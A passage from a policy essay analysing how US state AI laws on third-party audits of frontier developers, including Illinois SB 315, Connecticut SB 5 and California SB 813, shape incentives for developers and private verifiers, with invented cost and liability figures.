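| Illinois SB 315 | Every large frontier developer, yearly from 2028 | The developer | Evidence of complying with the law | Rules on competence and financial ties, but no licence |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Companies that volunteer for the pilot, from July 2027 | Typically the company | A seal and some help in court | A state department approves up to five |
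| California SB 813 | Companies that volunteer | The company may pay | Evidence that a court can weigh | A state agency can designate, suspend or remove them |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody has to get one | No change | Nothing extra | Compulsory registration from 2029, with removal for misconduct |
| FRONTIER Act, not yet passed | The largest frontier developers | Typically the developer | Evidence of complying with the law | A licence, with federal oversight |

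### Why a duty ends free riding

If all five developers in the earlier example have to buy an audit, each pays 10 and gains 4 from each of the five audits, so each ends up 10 better off. A developer that skipped its own audit while the others complied would do even better, gaining 16 and paying nothing. A legal duty to buy an audit removes this incentive to skip if the expected penalty is more than 6.

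If a real audit cost $1 million and the proportions stayed the same, a developer would save $600,000 by skipping it. A $1 million fine would deter this if the chance of paying it were above 60%. If the audit cost $5 million, skipping it would save $3 million, which equals Illinois's higher fine. Bad publicity and lost government contracts would have to provide the rest of the deterrent.

A missing audit should be obvious under Illinois's law, unlike under New York City's law on hiring software. Illinois defines the companies it covers by revenue and computing power and requires them to publish their reports, so anyone can see if a report from OpenAI or Google is missing.

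People outside Illinois also benefit because they can read the same reports. Other states can free ride on Illinois, but this does little harm because the developers pay for the audits.

A legal duty to be audited doesn't cover companies below the revenue threshold. A developer with revenue of $400 million may have a very capable model and need no audit under Illinois law, while still benefiting from any trust that its larger rivals' audits create. Lowering the threshold would cover that developer but also burden firms for which a $1 million audit is a serious expense. Model size may be a better guide to danger than company size, and a levy could pay for the audits of small firms with dangerous models.

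### What a legal benefit is worth, and who pays for it

A state that doesn't want to compel developers can reward them instead. In the same example, a developer that buys an audit on its own pays 10 and gets back 4, so a legal benefit worth 6 would make the audit worth buying. The state doesn't have to spend anything, because the cost falls on injured people who would otherwise have won compensation, or more of it.

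Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance each year of causing harm for which a court would award $500 million, and a careless one has a 3% chance. Their expected payments are $5 million and $15 million a year. A certificate might cut the chance of losing in court by a tenth if the court treats it only as evidence, or by half if the court presumes that the developer took care.

| Effect of a certificate in court | Yearly value to the careful developer | Yearly value to the careless developer |
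|---|---|---|
| Evidence, cutting the chance of losing by a tenth | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Presumption of care, cutting it by half | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Complete shield | $5 million | $15 million |

On these invented figures, the presumption California dropped would have made a $1 million audit worthwhile for the careful developer. The law it passed might justify a light audit at most. Developers could still want a certificate to win customers, but SB 813 probably won't create much demand by itself.

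The careless developer gains three times as much as the careful one from each kind of certificate. Unless verifiers reliably reject careless developers, a legal benefit attracts the developers that least deserve it, as TRUSTe's seal attracted untrustworthy websites.

A legal benefit can also weaken a developer's other reasons to be safe. Suppose the careless developer could spend $3 million to cut its risk from 3% to 2%. With full liability, this saves it $5 million, so it spends the money. A presumption of care reduces the saving to $2.5 million and a complete shield eliminates it, so in either case the developer spends the money only if the verifier requires it. Weil makes the more general point that liability gives developers a reason to reduce risk by any method that is worth its cost, while a shield gives them a reason to do only what earns the shield.

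Ball replies that a catastrophe would bankrupt most AI developers, and he cites evidence from other industries that companies tend to ignore risks that large. He also doubts that courts would handle smaller cases well. If liability does little to prevent catastrophes, little is lost by giving it up in exchange for a certificate with real conditions.

But this reply also undermines the incentive Ball relies on. A developer that ignores its liability for a catastrophe won't pay much for protection from it. It would buy the certificate mainly to protect itself from ordinary lawsuits, and would look for a verifier that made this easy. One of Ball's readers added that liability may be the best protection against dangers nobody has thought of, because no technical standard can cover them.

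Ball is open to a weaker shield. Above a certain amount of harm, complete protection could give way to a presumption that the developer took reasonable care. Alternatively, developers could be liable for harm serious enough to make them lose their certificate. He sees a difficulty with the first idea, because a court usually establishes the amount of harm only at the end of a case, and the parties would need an estimate at the start.

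### Honesty under a duty and under a reward

When every large developer has an audit, having one no longer wins customers. Developers then want the cheapest audit the law allows, and careful auditors may struggle to find work. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they get an assessment only because the law requires it. Assessors then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing models just for show. Both could be right, because a token audit is less likely to satisfy a detailed requirement than a vague one.

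Under a voluntary scheme, developers that want to learn from the audit may volunteer first, and they are likely to cooperate more. But a valuable legal benefit also attracts developers that want only the certificate. If courts treat every licensed verifier's certificate alike, a lenient verifier gives a developer the same legal protection as a strict one for less money.

California's weak benefit has an advantage over the presumption it replaced. A court that only has to consider an audit can also weigh its quality. If a plaintiff's lawyer shows that the verifier spent three days on the audit and never saw the model's safeguards, the certificate may not help the developer much. The developer would therefore have a reason to choose a verifier that could defend its work in court. A complete shield would remove that reason, because the case would end before anyone examined the audit.

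### Will verifiers compete by being lenient?

Scholl objects that verifiers chosen by developers will compete on speed and cost and do only the minimum that the government requires, because doing more would be bad business. This is close to what Clark and Hadfield intended, since their regulators were meant to compete on cost while the licence guaranteed the outcome. Scholl and they disagree about whether the licence can guarantee it.

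Speed may matter even more to a developer than the fee. Suppose a new model will earn its developer $2 million a day. One verifier needs 20 business days before the launch, which AEF-1 describes as often necessary, and another needs five. The faster verifier gets the model on sale three weeks earlier, which is worth $42 million. The difference between a $500,000 fee and a $1 million one is small by comparison. A verifier could therefore keep its full fee, cut its tests and present the shorter review as more efficient.

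Customers may not object to a lenient verifier. People who buy a building want it to meet a strict fire code because they might be inside when it burns. AI buyers have less reason to worry, because much of the harm would fall on other people. Scholl suspects that some would see a verifier's leniency as a sign that the developer was concentrating on useful features. Buyers in financial markets have far more at stake than AI buyers, and the certifiers in those markets still failed before 2008.

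Supporters of IVOs reply that the government can revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Under Ball's plan, every developer the verifier had certified would then also lose its protection from lawsuits. He argues that this makes a verifier care especially about large harms, because a state would take such a disruptive step only after serious damage.

The effect on other developers could also deter the state from revoking a verifier's licence. If a verifier has certified four of six developers and one of the four causes an accident, revoking the verifier's licence would strip the other three of protection even though they had done nothing wrong. All four would lobby against the revocation. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because too few would remain. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, were fined only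 $745,000. A government would probably find it easier to fine a verifier, or to stop it taking new clients for a year, than to close it.

The threat of losing a licence is weaker still when there are only a few developers. Clark and Hadfield warned in 2020 that two or three companies would not support a competitive market of regulators, since each regulator needs several clients and has to fear losing some of them. If five verifiers shared six developers, four would have only one client. A verifier with one client would lose all its business if it refused that client a certificate, and would lose no more if the government revoked its licence. So being lenient would be at least as profitable as being strict, however likely the government was to find out.

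### The expertise that revocation needs

The government must be able to recognise leniency before it can revoke a verifier's licence for it. As Weil argues, that takes the expertise that private verifiers were meant to save the government from needing. It also takes enough independence to withstand pressure from powerful companies. Clark and Hadfield had already conceded much of this when they wrote that regulation is "only as good as the capacity and willingness of governments to regulate".

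Among the grounds for removing a verifier under SB 813 are false statements in its application, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. A government could investigate most of these without specialist expertise, using a competent lawyer or accountant. The list also includes failing to follow appropriate standards and conduct that casts doubt on a verifier's competence. A verifier that keeps perfect records and has no conflicts but runs tests that are too easy would break only these last two rules, and proving it would take a specialist.

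Clark and Hadfield hoped to reduce the government's work by having it supervise five or ten regulators instead of perhaps 1,000 companies. The reduction would be large in overseeing ordinary businesses that use AI, such as those that might join Connecticut's pilot, but small in overseeing frontier developers, because there are about as many of them as there would be verifiers.

Weil's argument doesn't defeat the whole idea, because checking an audit can take fewer people than doing one. If auditing six developers takes 120 specialists, a government that repeats a fifth of the work needs about 24, and the developers pay for the rest. Those 24 would have to be as good as the people they check, and the government would have to pay them enough to stay. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports a 2025 estimate by the state's agency that a register of auditors would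 cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The upper figure equals the whole budget of the federal government's AI testing centre, but it isn't clear that the money would pay for anyone able to repeat a test.

One of Ball's readers, who works in mortgage finance, offered the American mortgage market as a comparison. Government-backed bodies there set minimum standards for home loans and leave the decisions to private lenders, which they can expel for bad lending. He wrote that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are large, fairly sophisticated and monitor lenders closely, while Ginnie Mae has always had too few staff and its programmes attract smaller lenders with less capital. This is one person's account, and the programmes serve different borrowers, which may also explain why they attract different lenders, but it fits the worry that weak supervision attracts weak firms.

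Rival verifiers could help the government oversee one another. Clark and Hadfield expected them to report competitors that won clients by cheating, since they would gain if those competitors were removed. But they could report cheating only if they saw enough of one another's work. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge their quality. Illinois requires each audit report to describe its methods, but the developer may redact parts of the description.

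Connecticut could find out fairly cheaply how much verifiers differ. The law requires a policy research institute to evaluate the pilot and recommend what to do next. The institute could submit an AI product with known faults to all five verifiers and compare how many faults each one found. If the verifiers that found the fewest faults also had the most clients, Scholl would have good evidence for his objection.
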